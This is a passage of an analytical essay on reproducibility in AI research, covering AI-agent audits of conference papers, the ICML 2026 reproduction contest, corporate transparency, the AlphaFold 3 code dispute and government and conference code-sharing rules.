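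Wang and colleagues also kept the papers the same, but improved the code instead of removing it. They had an AI agent repair the code and add installation instructions, scripts to start each experiment and a written guide. Four AI models then tried to reproduce 1,029 results with the original code and with the improved version. Their average success rate rose from 76.4 to 92.6 percent. In a smaller test on 12 papers, one model's success rate fell from 93 to 87.8 percent when it lacked only the repaired code, and to 89.2 percent when it lacked only the guide.

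The quality of shared code does seem to matter, at least when AI agents do the work, contrary to what Gundersen and colleagues found. But Wang and colleagues used only results that people had already reproduced, so their experiment shows that good artifacts help outsiders repeat a repeatable result. It was not designed to test whether artifacts help outsiders recognize a false result, which is what accountability most requires.

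### A study that could settle the matter

A stronger study would compare people with and without code on the same papers, and would also find out whether each paper's claim is true. A conference could organize it as follows:

1. It collects complete code and data for about 150 papers, including papers whose authors would not normally share.
2. It gives each paper to two independent teams. Both receive the paper and the data, and a coin toss decides which one also receives the code.
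3. Each team has 40 hours to judge whether the paper's main claim holds.
4. A third team, with more time and the authors' help, tests the claim with many seeds and new data. Its verdict serves as the correct answer.

Both teams would work on the same papers, so differences between authors could not explain a gap between the teams. The third team is necessary because reproducing an error such as data leakage would otherwise count in favor of sharing code. The organizers could also plant known errors in some of the papers to see which team noticed them.

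The paired attempts would take 12,000 hours, or six to seven years of one person's work. That is a lot of work but feasible, since Olszewski and colleagues spent more. AI agents could probably do some of it more cheaply. With 150 papers, the study would have a good chance of detecting a difference as small as that between 60 and 75 percent.

It would measure only how code helps the people who receive it. To test whether authors are more careful when they expect to share, a conference would have to randomly choose which authors must share and tell them before they run their experiments.

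## Whether anyone can afford to check

Even when authors shared their files, few people checked them until recently, because checking a paper takes skilled labor to understand another team's code and computing power to run it.

Volunteers do most of the work. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, leimao (2026) describes taking time from work and weekends to oversee the reviews of 16 papers for one conference. Some software engineering conferences ask people to test authors' artifacts, but *Artisan* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) notes that these conferences do so only once, and only for some papers, because the testing is so laborious. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research in which evaluators without explicit standards made judgments that were inconsistent across reviewers, conferences and years.

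Computing can cost even more. Schaeffer (2026) describes retesting a single paper from ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. The paper reported that min-p sampling, a way of choosing a language model's next word, beat the alternatives. Schaeffer's team gave four such methods equal tuning on nine models, and the advantage disappeared. The retest took about 6,000 hours on A100 processors, or $12,000 at an assumed price of two dollars an hour. The paper kept its main conclusions after some corrections, and the conference's chairs told Schaeffer's team to post a comment on the website that hosts the reviews.

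AI agents could reduce the labor of checking. An agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and responding to the results. Three large audits in which agents checked conference papers suggest that reading code has become cheap, but running the experiments often has not.

### Reading the code

Reviewers seldom have time to study unfamiliar code, so hardly anyone verifies the reproducibility checklists that authors fill in. To address this, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built a program called AuditOwl, described in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, and used it on 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. An agent compares each paper's claims with its code and lists discrepancies, and a second pass tries to refute each one. For about half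 of the findings, the agent also writes a small test that a person can run.

AuditOwl could retrieve code for 87 of the papers. It reported 609 discrepancies in them, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 as high or medium severity. Most involved code that was incomplete or did not match the paper's description. Only 8 percent of papers had identifiable code behind every result AuditOwl tried to trace.

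Eleven machine learning researchers then judged 120 of the findings, from 30 papers. They considered two (1.7 percent) incorrect and twelve (10.0 percent) either incorrect or trivial. This is an impressive result, though two mistakes in 120 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6 percent. At the observed rates, if mistakes are independent, a paper with seven findings has about an 11 percent chance of at least one incorrect finding, and a 52 percent chance of at least one that is incorrect or trivial.

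The researchers judged only the problems AuditOwl reported, so their verdicts do not show how many it missed. The 8 percent figure is also less certain than the error rates, because an agent that overlooks a file will conclude that the code is missing. Most of the work is comparing documents, and code can match a paper's description perfectly but still not produce the published score when run.

In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents miss problems that people have found in machine learning code. They collected complaints posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code, about the code for 1,149 papers, and asked agents to find problems in the same code without running it. For about 90 percent of the papers, the best agent raised at least one problem related to a human complaint, although agents were worse at locating the exact fault. The test is lenient because one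 match is enough, so an agent that lists many problems has many chances. It also leaves out errors that no human had noticed.

### Running the experiments

SAI, a company that the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan co-founded, published a more demanding audit in July 2026. Its agents downloaded papers' code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with the published results. The sample was all 168 papers that ICML 2026 had selected for talks from 23,918 submissions, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), so reviewers had already picked them out as among the best at the conference.

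The agents reproduced more than 40 percent of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80 percent in eight of those. Press reports disagree about how many papers these 34 came from. 机器之心 uses the 105 audits that SAI completed as the total, while *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) uses the 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims.

| Claims reproduced | Papers | Share of 105 | Share of 92 |
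|---|---|---|---|
| More than 40% | 34 | 32% | 37% |
| More than 80% | 8 | 8% | 9% |

The smaller total is perhaps more likely, because a percentage means little for a paper with only one or two claims, but the choice hardly affects the result. 程 makes a more serious mistake in saying that the other 58 papers could not be reproduced. The agents may have reproduced up to 40 percent of the claims in any of them, and the score counts an experiment that an agent never ran as a failure. The median score rose from 28 to 30 percent to between 42 and 50 percent when SAI left out experiments that its agents had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for.

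Even the higher figure is well below the 70 percent that Wang and colleagues found at the same conference, but the two are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues dropped papers with missing artifacts and counted results rather than claims. SAI, which 程 describes as a research-review company, also has a commercial interest in a high failure rate, because it makes the company's product look more necessary.

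SAI's individual findings are more convincing than its averages, because anyone with the files can check them. One paper described its method as training only 0.77 percent of a model's parameters, but in the released model the figure was 6.31 percent, about eight times as high. Another contained a table of scores from a judge model, but the released code included neither that model nor any script that could produce the table.

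Press reports also give SAI's estimate of what a complete rerun would cost at Google Cloud's public prices, as distinct from what its audit cost. The median was about $8,900 per paper, but the estimate exceeded $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers and was almost $2.2 million for one. A university with its own machines might pay less, and someone who doubts one table could rerun only that part. Still, at the median cost for this group, rerunning every ICML submission would cost over $200 million. Agents reduce the time someone spends getting the code to work, but the experiments still need the same processors for the same number of hours.

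### A contest to check a whole conference

The company Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and AlphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing papers, tried to spread the work among volunteers. For 19 days in July and August 2026, participants sent coding agents to test claims from ICML papers and published logbooks of what happened. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. An automated judge read them, with these results:

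| Outcome | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | about 512 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 | 11% |

The categories overlap, and the first is a low bar, because one verified claim is enough however many others failed.

The contest found real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a program that trained its model toward a different objective from the one in the paper's theory. In another paper, padding tokens, the filler symbols that make inputs equally long, had distorted the evaluation. According to Abid, some authors have begun to correct their papers. But some supposed falsifications were themselves wrong. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026)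 mentions one that the organizers withdrew because the contestant had compared running times in different units.

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked, for a total of at most $15,000. That is about $7 for each paper examined, compared with SAI's $8,900 for a full rerun, although participants could also spend their own money. As one would expect with so little funding, many tests were small or inconclusive. In one particularly weak logbook in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena examined a paper about benchmarks for speculative decoding, a technique that makes language models produce text faster. The experiment consisted of giving a small model five mathematics problems, and the model solved three.

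The scoring rules may have discouraged careful checking. Hugging Face (2026) gave two points for fully reproducing a claim, two for fully falsifying it, one for a small-scale "toy" reproduction and none for anything else. Rewarding both verdicts equally was sensible, since it gave nobody a reason to favor or attack a paper. But contestants who could not tell whether a claim held earned nothing, which encouraged them to reach a verdict anyway. The rules also rewarded speed. The runner-up, ProCreations, submitted 352 logbooks, more than 18 a day.

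In a discussion that ProCreations started, another user re-analyzed the verdicts and found 405 cases in which one contestant had recorded a claim as verified and another had recorded it as falsified. These conflicts involved 142 of the runner-up's 267 falsifications. One disputed claim was that a mathematical result held for a quantity up to and including 2/3. The runner-up tested exactly 2/3 and found that the result failed. Another contestant found that it held at four values between 0.1 and 0.5, and dismissed a failure at 0.66 as slow convergence. The automated judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its own verdict, so the user concluded that a verdict describes the logbook rather than the paper.

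### What a failed run means

An agent may fail to reproduce a result because the paper is wrong, but it may also run out of time, lack permission to use the data, install the wrong software or misunderstand the instructions. Dong and colleagues measured how often such failures called for a response from authors. They audited 36 papers accepted at the STAI-X 2026 conference before publication, and treated each of the 133 experimental tables and figures as a separate result. The agent could spend up to 30 minutes on each. A second agent then considered whether the authors needed to explain or repair anything, given what they had already disclosed on a checklist.

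| | Authors needed to act | No action needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run failed | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| Run produced output | 3 | 45 | 48 |

If the conference had treated every failed run as an error, it would have been wrong in about 80 percent of those cases by this standard. It would also have missed three results for which the code ran but gave output that was incomplete or did not match the paper. A typical harmless failure was an experiment that needed more time than the agent was allowed. The failed runs gave no reason to doubt the 68 results, but they did not show that the results were correct.

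Agents also make mistakes. For one paper at STAI-X, the agent reported that code was missing, but a human reviewer found the calculation in another file. A worse mistake occurred at Agents4Science, a conference for research done by AI. In the *Code Audit Report* on one submission, the AI auditor reported a critical fault because the code called for the OpenAI models GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini, which it treated as nonexistent. The models did exist, but the auditor's knowledge was out of date. A human reader would probably have noticed the mistake at once, but if the paper had been rejected automatically, its author would have had to appeal.

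Giving agents more information about a paper prevents some mistakes and causes others. Dong and colleagues repeated their audit three times on ten papers, with and without the authors' completed checklists. The agent asked for action on 27 to 29 of 39 results without the checklists and on 21 to 25 with them. Much of the difference presumably came from limitations that authors had already explained. But in one case the checklist included instructions to build a table from saved results, and the agent followed them in all three runs. An agent without the checklist looked further and found that the program used to generate the data had a different threshold from the one in the paper. A dishonest author could exploit this by directing the agent to the parts of the code that work.

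### Papers that escape

AuditOwl could not examine the 13 papers in its sample that had no retrievable code. According to 机器之心, only 104 of the 168 papers in SAI's audit had public code, and the others are in effect impossible to challenge. This creates a bad incentive, because authors can keep a clean record by withholding code that an agent might otherwise use to find and publish a list of seven discrepancies.

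The contest avoided part of this problem because Hugging Face, in its guide for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, told them to attempt an independent reproduction even when authors had released no code or data. But authors can dismiss a failed reimplementation more easily than a failed rerun. Auditors could more simply list papers without code as unchecked instead of leaving them out. SAI's headline result would then be that agents reproduced more than 80 percent of the claims in eight of 168 papers, with at least 63 papers unchecked.

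Code alone is often not enough to check a result. *AutoSOTA*, a project in which AI agents do research, released 188 sets of reports, code and results. *Beyond the Text* (2026) excluded 92 of them from its tests because they lacked the evidence for a reliable check. It excluded 79 for missing datasets or trained models and ten for missing code.

Four papers in SAI's audit relied on models that are no longer available, which 程 says makes their results permanently impossible to reproduce. The original experiments can't be rerun, but whether an outsider can still reach the same conclusion with another model depends on the claim. If the claim is that a way of writing prompts improves language models in general, they can test it on a similar model. The contest's rules counted such substitutions as full reproductions, as long as the original model was not itself the subject of the research. If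 the claim is that one particular model makes a certain kind of mistake, nobody can test it once that model is gone.

Companies can cause a milder version of the problem by updating a model without withdrawing it. Mossel (2026) argues in *The Refutability Gap* that continuous updates to language models make research on their reasoning irreproducible. This weakens accountability because authors can always blame a failed check on the new model. They could prevent this by saving the original outputs, so that others can at least recalculate the scores, and by repeating the main experiment on a model whose weights anyone can download and keep.

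### A comparison with economics

Economics shows what agents can do when authors have to supply their files. Several leading economics journals have long required a replication package, meaning the code and usually the data behind an article. For *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) collected all 4,452 available packages from five top journals since 2000 and had a language model try to reproduce the calculations. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices (78 percent).

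This is the rate of flagged articles, not of false findings. An article with hundreds of numbers is flagged for a single mismatch, possibly in an appendix. The work is also unfinished, especially for the appendices. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which sells language models, though the company does not endorse the results.

With the packages, the workflow could also test how fragile the results were. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit from the data changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100 percent, much as New Zealand's one bad year lowered Reinhart and Rogoff's average. This test goes beyond repeating a calculation, and people would be unlikely to do it by hand for so many articles.

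The workflow sometimes reduced computing costs as well. In 496 articles, it found a way to do a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy. Machine learning researchers probably can't expect savings this large on training runs, because the expense already gives them strong reasons to make training efficient. But their evaluation and data-processing code may be as inefficient as anyone else's.

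### What error rates would be good enough

The acceptable error rate for an audit in peer review depends on what happens when it flags a paper. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to a question that the authors can answer in a few minutes. If it leads to rejection, a student could lose a job.

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers with code, 100 of them contain an error that would overturn the main claim, and an audit catches 60 of those. 程 reports a similar detection rate for a different kind of AI checker, which uses GPT-5 to look for errors in the text of papers and catches about 60 percent of them. The table shows how many flagged papers would be flawed, depending on how often the audit wrongly flags a sound one.

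| Sound papers wrongly flagged | Flawed papers flagged | Flagged papers that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 900 (10%) | 60 | 40% |
| 45 of 900 (5%) | 60 | 57% |
| 9 of 900 (1%) | 60 | 87% |
| 3 of 900 (0.3%) | 60 | 95% |

Even the accuracy in the first row would justify asking authors for an explanation. Before letting an audit reject papers by itself, a conference should probably want a false-alarm rate close to the last row's, one in 300 sound papers. None of these audits has been shown to come close. AuditOwl's 1.7 percent is an error rate per finding, and a paper has about seven findings. Counting flags would not help, because the GPT-5 checker flagged 99.2 percent of the papers it checked. The conference would need to know how often an audit wrongly reports a fatal error, which it could measure by running the audit on papers whose results independent teams had confirmed with new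 data.

A clean audit would also be weak evidence that a paper is sound. In the second row, 895 papers pass, and 40 of them are flawed. A paper that passes therefore has about a 4.5 percent chance of a fatal error, down from 10 percent. That is useful, but a conference that awarded badges on this basis would certify those 40 papers too. Planting errors in papers would show how many an audit misses.

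Audits also need to be consistent. When Dong and colleagues ran the same audit three times with the completed checklists, it flagged 22, 25 and 21 of the 39 results as needing action. Human reviewers are inconsistent too, but authors can ask them for their reasons. For a serious accusation, a conference could require that the finding recur in separate audits and come with a test the authors can run themselves.

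Conferences could therefore reasonably use audits now to suggest questions, if a person approves each one before the authors see it. They would have to change some of their rules. ICML 2026 had two policies on language models in reviewing, and leimao notes that the stricter one banned them.

STAI-X worked in roughly this way. Its reviewers approved 20 requests to ten author teams, including nine requests about a single submission. At the same rate, a conference with ICML's 23,918 submissions would have about 13,000 requests. If each took a reviewer 15 minutes, that would average about eight minutes per submission, a small addition to an ordinary review. STAI-X would not publish a paper with unresolved problems. All ten teams changed their code, and two also revised their papers.

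## Which actors are responsible

Few organizations have used their power to refuse papers the way STAI-X did. Authors write the papers, but their employers may own the code. Reviewers only advise, journals and conferences decide what to publish, and a funder or government may have paid for the work. Any of them could make results easier to check, but each has some reason to think someone else is responsible.

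### Who could do what

*Towards Reproducible Artificial Intelligence* (De Waard, Roffel and colleagues, 2020) divides the work of making AI research reproducible between researchers and publishers. All eight authors worked for Elsevier, a large scientific publisher that also does AI research.

They ask researchers to describe every step of their methods, even those that seem too obvious to mention. Researchers should also keep numbered versions of their data, as programmers do with code, because a dataset can change during a project. To make a program behave the same way on other machines, they can pack it in a container, a file that holds the program and all the software it needs. De Waard and colleagues warn that a container can hide its contents, so researchers should document those too.

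They think publishers should treat code and data as part of the paper. Authors often give only a web address for their code, and the link can stop working. Publishers could instead give each dataset and program a permanent identifier that others can cite. Publishers can also organize reproducibility checks. From 2015, Elsevier helped the editors of the journal *Information Systems* start a section on reproducibility. Selected authors give reviewers their code, data and software environment. The reviewers repeat the experiment with the authors' help and publish an account of what happened.

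This is a sensible plan for storing research, but it makes hardly anyone responsible for checking that research. The section in *Information Systems* covers selected papers in one of Elsevier's 2,800 journals at the time. De Waard and colleagues also say little about employers, funders or governments, apart from a closing appeal for everyone to work together.

Gundersen (2019), in *Standing on the Feet of Giants*, considers more of these actors and explains why authors are reluctant to share code and data. Documentation takes time, users keep asking questions after publication, few institutions reward the effort, and competitors may use the files to write the next paper first. He suggests that universities could store code and data and have their own staff maintain them, and that funders could reserve some of their money for applicants who agree to share everything.

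The table combines these proposals with the excuses that come up in disputes over AI research.

| Actor | Duty that others claim for it | Power to act | Usual excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Document and share the work | They know what they did | It takes time and helps rivals |
| Employers | Allow release and pay for upkeep | They often own the code and data | Competitors would benefit |
| Reviewers | Compare the claims with the evidence | They can recommend rejection | They are unpaid and may not get the code |
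| Conferences and journals | Set rules and enforce them | They can refuse to publish | Some work deserves an exception |
| Funders | Make sharing a condition of grants | They can withhold money | Privacy and trade secrets get in the way |
| Governments | Set rules for research they pay for or use | They can make law | Much company research is private |

Authors have the strongest duty, because they know best what they did. Kou would add that they choose the words of their claims. But Coakley and colleagues point out that employers may require their researchers to withhold code or data. The authors then have to answer for a paper that their employer has prevented others from checking.

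### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a bad outcome, each can truthfully say that others contributed too, and it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

The invented hospital program, which memorized 20 of its 100 test patients because of duplicate records, shows how this could happen. The student who trained the program assumed that the hospital had removed duplicates, and the hospital assumed that the researchers would do it. The professor trusted the student, the reviewers trusted the authors' checklist, the conference trusted the reviewers, and the funder trusted the conference. Each assumption was fairly reasonable, but nobody checked the records for duplicates.

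Making more people responsible for a check can make it less likely to happen. Suppose a reviewer who knows she alone is responsible for the code has a 50 percent chance of reading it. If three reviewers share the job and each expects the others to do it, each might have only a 10 percent chance. The chance that at least one of them reads it is then 27 percent, or 1 − 0.9³.

Some of the doctoral students whom Hrckova and colleagues interviewed said they did not document their code carefully because reviewers did not require it. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that reviewers rarely mention the code even when they have it.

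It helps to hold each actor responsible only for what it controlled. The student can answer for how she prepared the data, and the conference for whether it asked about duplicates. Responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided, so the student's carelessness does not excuse a conference that failed to enforce its own rules.

Coakley and colleagues propose that authors should share by default and that anyone who cannot share should have to say why. Even if the reason is poor, readers would know whether to direct their questions to the author, the hospital or the company's lawyers.

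### Whether companies share less than universities

The evidence is mixed on whether companies are mostly to blame, as researchers often say. It depends heavily on whether one looks at conference papers or at companies' most important models.

Gundersen checked whether 325 empirical papers from the AAAI and IJCAI conferences between 2013 and 2016 documented each of 16 things, such as their hypothesis, training data and hardware. Papers written only by academics documented 15 of the 16 more often than papers with authors from outside academia, and the two groups tied on the other.

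Only three of the differences were statistically significant. Academics shared their training data in 61 percent of papers, against 40 percent for the other group. They specified their hardware in 30 percent, against 14, and stated a hypothesis in 6 percent, against none. Only 9 percent of the academic papers and 5 percent of the others shared the code for their method.

The sample provides little evidence about companies in general. Of the 57 papers in the second group, companies wrote only ten without academic partners. Eight others were collaborations with government bodies or private research institutes. Microsoft and IBM were involved in about half of the 57. The pattern still surprised Gundersen, because reviewers at these conferences do not know who wrote a paper and are supposed to hold everyone to the same standard.

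Coakley and colleagues, who had far more data, compared seven kinds of documentation between academic papers and papers with at least one company author, at each of five conferences in each year from 2014 to 2024. Of the 378 comparisons, academic papers were ahead in 177, company papers were ahead in 200, and one was a tie. If each comparison were a coin toss, a gap at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time, so Coakley and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic difference.

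Academic papers were usually ahead on documentation until 2017, and company papers have usually been ahead since 2018, so the two periods roughly cancel out in the total. The study therefore doesn't contradict Gundersen's, which covered only the earlier period. Coakley and colleagues found that academic papers were ahead on six of the seven kinds of documentation at the conferences both studies covered.

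The method also has limits. It records only who was ahead in each comparison, so a lead of one percentage point counts as much as a lead of thirty. It also classifies a paper by four professors and one Google employee as a company paper.

There is also a selection effect, because companies choose what to publish. Suppose a company carries out 100 studies a year:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
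| Studies carried out | 100 | 100 |
| Papers published | 80 | 30 |
| Papers with code | 32 | 24 |
| Share of papers with code | 40% | 80% |

The company appears twice as open in the later year, but it shares code for fewer studies and publishes nothing about 70 of them. A survey of published papers cannot detect this. Coakley and colleagues suggest that something similar may have happened. Company authors' share of conference papers has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021, and the papers companies still publish may be mostly academic in character, with code that no longer gives them an advantage.

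This probably isn't the whole explanation. Company papers moved ahead in 2018, when companies' share of papers was near its peak and they had not yet started to withdraw. Companies also have their own reasons to share. Gundersen mentions that open software makes a company look innovative and trains future employees in its tools, and that Apple began to let its researchers publish because it was struggling to hire them.

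### What companies disclose about their main models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index examines work closer to what companies may be holding back from conferences. For the 2025 edition, which covers companies' flagship models, Wan and colleagues added stricter questions about reproducibility. A company gets credit for a reproducible test only if it publishes the code and the prompts (the exact instructions given to the model).

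| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 2 |
| Results of tests for risks before release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the risk tests | 1 |
| Code to train and run the model | 1 |
| Code and prompts to repeat tests of safety measures | 0 |

Wan and colleagues attribute the first row to marketing, since good results help sell the model. Letting others repeat the tests benefits a company less and might embarrass it. They think companies say less about risks because disclosing them could be used against the companies in court.

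Companies have become less willing to take part in transparency reporting. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent in 2024. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said that it was not really an AI developer, another that its staff were too busy, and a third that this kind of transparency did not suit a firm that sells to other businesses. The third reason is unconvincing because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. The 2024 and 2025 scores are hard to compare because only nine of the 100 questions were unchanged.

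The large differences between companies suggest that secrecy is mostly a choice. IBM received all 34 points for disclosing the data, computing and other resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral received none. But IBM may have had less to lose from disclosure. It put the total cost of one of its models at $10 million, and Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models thought to have needed the most computing.

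### AlphaFold 3

In 2024 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published one of its most valuable models, AlphaFold 3, in a leading journal, and nearly every actor in the first table had to take a position. AlphaFold programs predict the shapes of proteins. The second version came with open code, which other scientists adapted for many purposes. AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spinoff that helped develop it, uses it to look for new medicines.

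Nature published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* on May 8, 2024, without the code. DeepMind instead offered pseudocode and a free website for noncommercial users. According to IndiaAI, DeepMind initially said that the website struck the right balance between access for research and its commercial ambitions. Privacy was not an obstacle to releasing the code, since the paper gives public sources for all its scientific data.

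Scientists objected almost at once. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, wrote an open letter to Nature's editors with these complaints:

- Roland Dunbrack, one of the ten authors of the letter, had reviewed the paper for Nature. He had asked for the code repeatedly and had not received it.
- The website allowed only ten predictions a day and did not accept new druglike molecules, although predicting how these bind to proteins was one of the paper's central claims.
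- Turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months.
- Nature had written policies on making code available and had not enforced them.

The letter accepts that companies may profit from their inventions, but its authors thought the disclosure would have been fine for an announcement on a company's website, not for a scientific paper. More than 650 people had endorsed it by May 16, and GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* later reported more than 1,000 signatures. Benjamin Haibe-Kains, who had led the complaint about Google's breast cancer system four years earlier, also signed it.

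Nature's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said Nature's policy is to help others get data and code "upon reasonable request", but it allows exceptions. Editors weigh many factors, including biosecurity, the risk that someone could use research to make a biological weapon. When they allow an exception, they work with the authors on a substitute, such as pseudocode that reviewers can see.

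After the letter had collected more than 500 signatures, DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. They kept the promise, and Goddard's *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (2024) announced the code to fellow researchers on November 11. Anyone who wanted the weights had to apply, which took two or three days, and could not use the program commercially. Abramson, Adler and colleagues' *Addendum* (2024), published in Nature on November 27, describes the release as inference code, which runs a trained model, so outsiders who wanted to repeat the training apparently still had to write much of the program themselves.

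### Who failed whom over AlphaFold 3

Nature probably bears most of the blame. It asked Dunbrack to review a program without giving him the code he requested, then published the paper despite having a code-sharing policy and the power to refuse. It also failed researchers with less famous papers, who may reasonably suspect that an editor would not have made the same exception for them.

Skipper's mention of biosecurity is not a convincing defense. She was describing the policy in general and did not say that this paper was dangerous. DeepMind's stated reason for the website was partly commercial, and it released the code six months later. The application process for the weights might have reduced the risk of misuse, but Nature could have asked for this in May. Biosecurity was also no reason to keep the code from a reviewer who had to treat the paper as confidential.

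DeepMind failed readers who wanted to test the claim about drugs, though it told them what it was withholding, and no law or grant seems to have required it to do more. The website also allowed some independent tests. Elofsson, in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, evaluated the program in a protein prediction contest while it was available only through the website. The limit of ten predictions a day slowed small tests but did not prevent them. A single user could have run each of the 71 pairings of antibodies with their targets in DeepMind's paper once in about eight days. The ban on new molecules was a bigger problem, because users could not get around it by waiting.

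The addendum lists 48 authors, most of whom presumably had no say over the release of the code. But one was Demis Hassabis, the head of both DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, who had the power to release it. The authors could therefore hardly have blamed their employer, and the problem of many hands is easier to resolve here than usual.

Dunbrack did what a reviewer could by asking for the evidence and, when he didn't get it, saying so in public. His request had no visible effect until hundreds of colleagues repeated it. The protest shows that damage to a reputation can work as a sanction, as Bovens argued. But scientists cared unusually strongly about AlphaFold 3, and few people would sign a letter about an ordinary conference paper with missing code.

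Some scientists preferred to build their own version of AlphaFold 3, called OpenFold3, which Science News describes in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. The founder of a drug company chairs the project's executive committee. Drug companies had a particular reason to want an alternative because AlphaFold 3's license excludes commercial use.

### What governments and funders require

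Governments and funders had no visible part in the AlphaFold 3 dispute, but they have since taken more interest in reproducibility. *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, lists nine qualities that science should have, starting with "reproducible" and "transparent". It does not define "reproducible", so agencies have had to interpret the term. The U.S. Treasury's *Tenets of Gold Standard Science* lists "replicable" first instead and explains that the principle covers both reproducibility and replicability.

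The order's most concrete requirement applies to scientific information that federal agencies produce or use. If an agency expects the information to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions, it must publish the underlying data and analyses, along with the models it used and their source code. An agency that had based a policy on Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet would generally have had to publish any copy it held.

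The order requires agencies to publish only what they possess, and only as far as practicable. They can withhold material to protect national security, personal information or confidential business information. The order also exempts the risk models that agencies use to choose whom to investigate or penalize. The people affected by these models might have the most reason to inspect them.

Under the order, a senior political appointee in each agency handles alleged violations, and the order gives outsiders no right to sue. This makes agency scientists more accountable to the administration, but not necessarily to other scientists, which could be a problem if their findings embarrass the administration.

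The order binds agency employees directly and directs agencies to hold their contractors to the same rules where practicable. The University of Texas Libraries' *Gold Standard Science* describes the order as also covering federally supported research, which would include much university research. Agencies would presumably apply it to universities through their own policies and grant terms.

The order does not cover research that a company funds itself. Suppose a company publishes a paper on a program that reads X-rays, and a health agency relies on the paper. If the agency has only the paper, it has no code to publish. If the company also supplied the code in confidence, the agency can withhold it as business information. Refusing to rely on the paper without the code would put more pressure on the company, but the order does not clearly require the agency to do so.

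European rules leave a similar gap. Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research funding program, expects grant holders to make their data as open as possible but allows exceptions, including for commercial interests. This expectation applies to companies that accept its grants, but not to research they finance themselves.

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies' own models once they put them on the European market. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and to publish a summary of their training data, but it does not require them to make published experiments reproducible. Companies that signed the code of practice under the act scored slightly higher on the transparency index. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to disclosures about how people may use the models. These disclosures do not help anyone repeat a test.

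A company can therefore avoid most of these rules by financing its own research instead of taking public money, but it must still follow a journal's rules to publish there. Editors and conference chairs currently have more power than governments over privately funded research, as long as they are willing to reject a famous paper.

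## Whether requirements change what authors do

Editors and conference chairs seldom refuse to publish a paper until its code is released, as Nature could have done with DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 paper. Most AI conferences instead encourage authors to share code and ask them to fill in a reproducibility checklist. Authors share more than they did before these rules existed, but sharing was already increasing, so it is hard to tell how much the rules contributed.

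### The NeurIPS 2019 program

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes three measures that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2019. Under the first, a code policy, the conference expected, but did not require, code with accepted papers that reported experiments with a new algorithm. Authors could wait to submit the code until the final version was due in October, after review had ended, so the policy gave reviewers no reason to reject a paper for missing code.

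The second measure was a checklist that authors had to complete when they submitted a paper and again for the final version. They answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions such as whether they had defined their error bars, which show how much a result varies.

The third was a challenge in which volunteers, many of them students in graduate courses, tried to reproduce accepted papers and published reports on their findings. They signed up for 173 of the 1,427 accepted papers, and conference reviewers assessed 84 reports. An accepted paper therefore had roughly a 6 percent chance of being the subject of a reviewed report.

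Pineau and colleagues compare code sharing with that at two other conferences:

| Conference | Policy on code | Papers with code at submission | Accepted papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may submit it | No figure | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Highly encouraged, and considered in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

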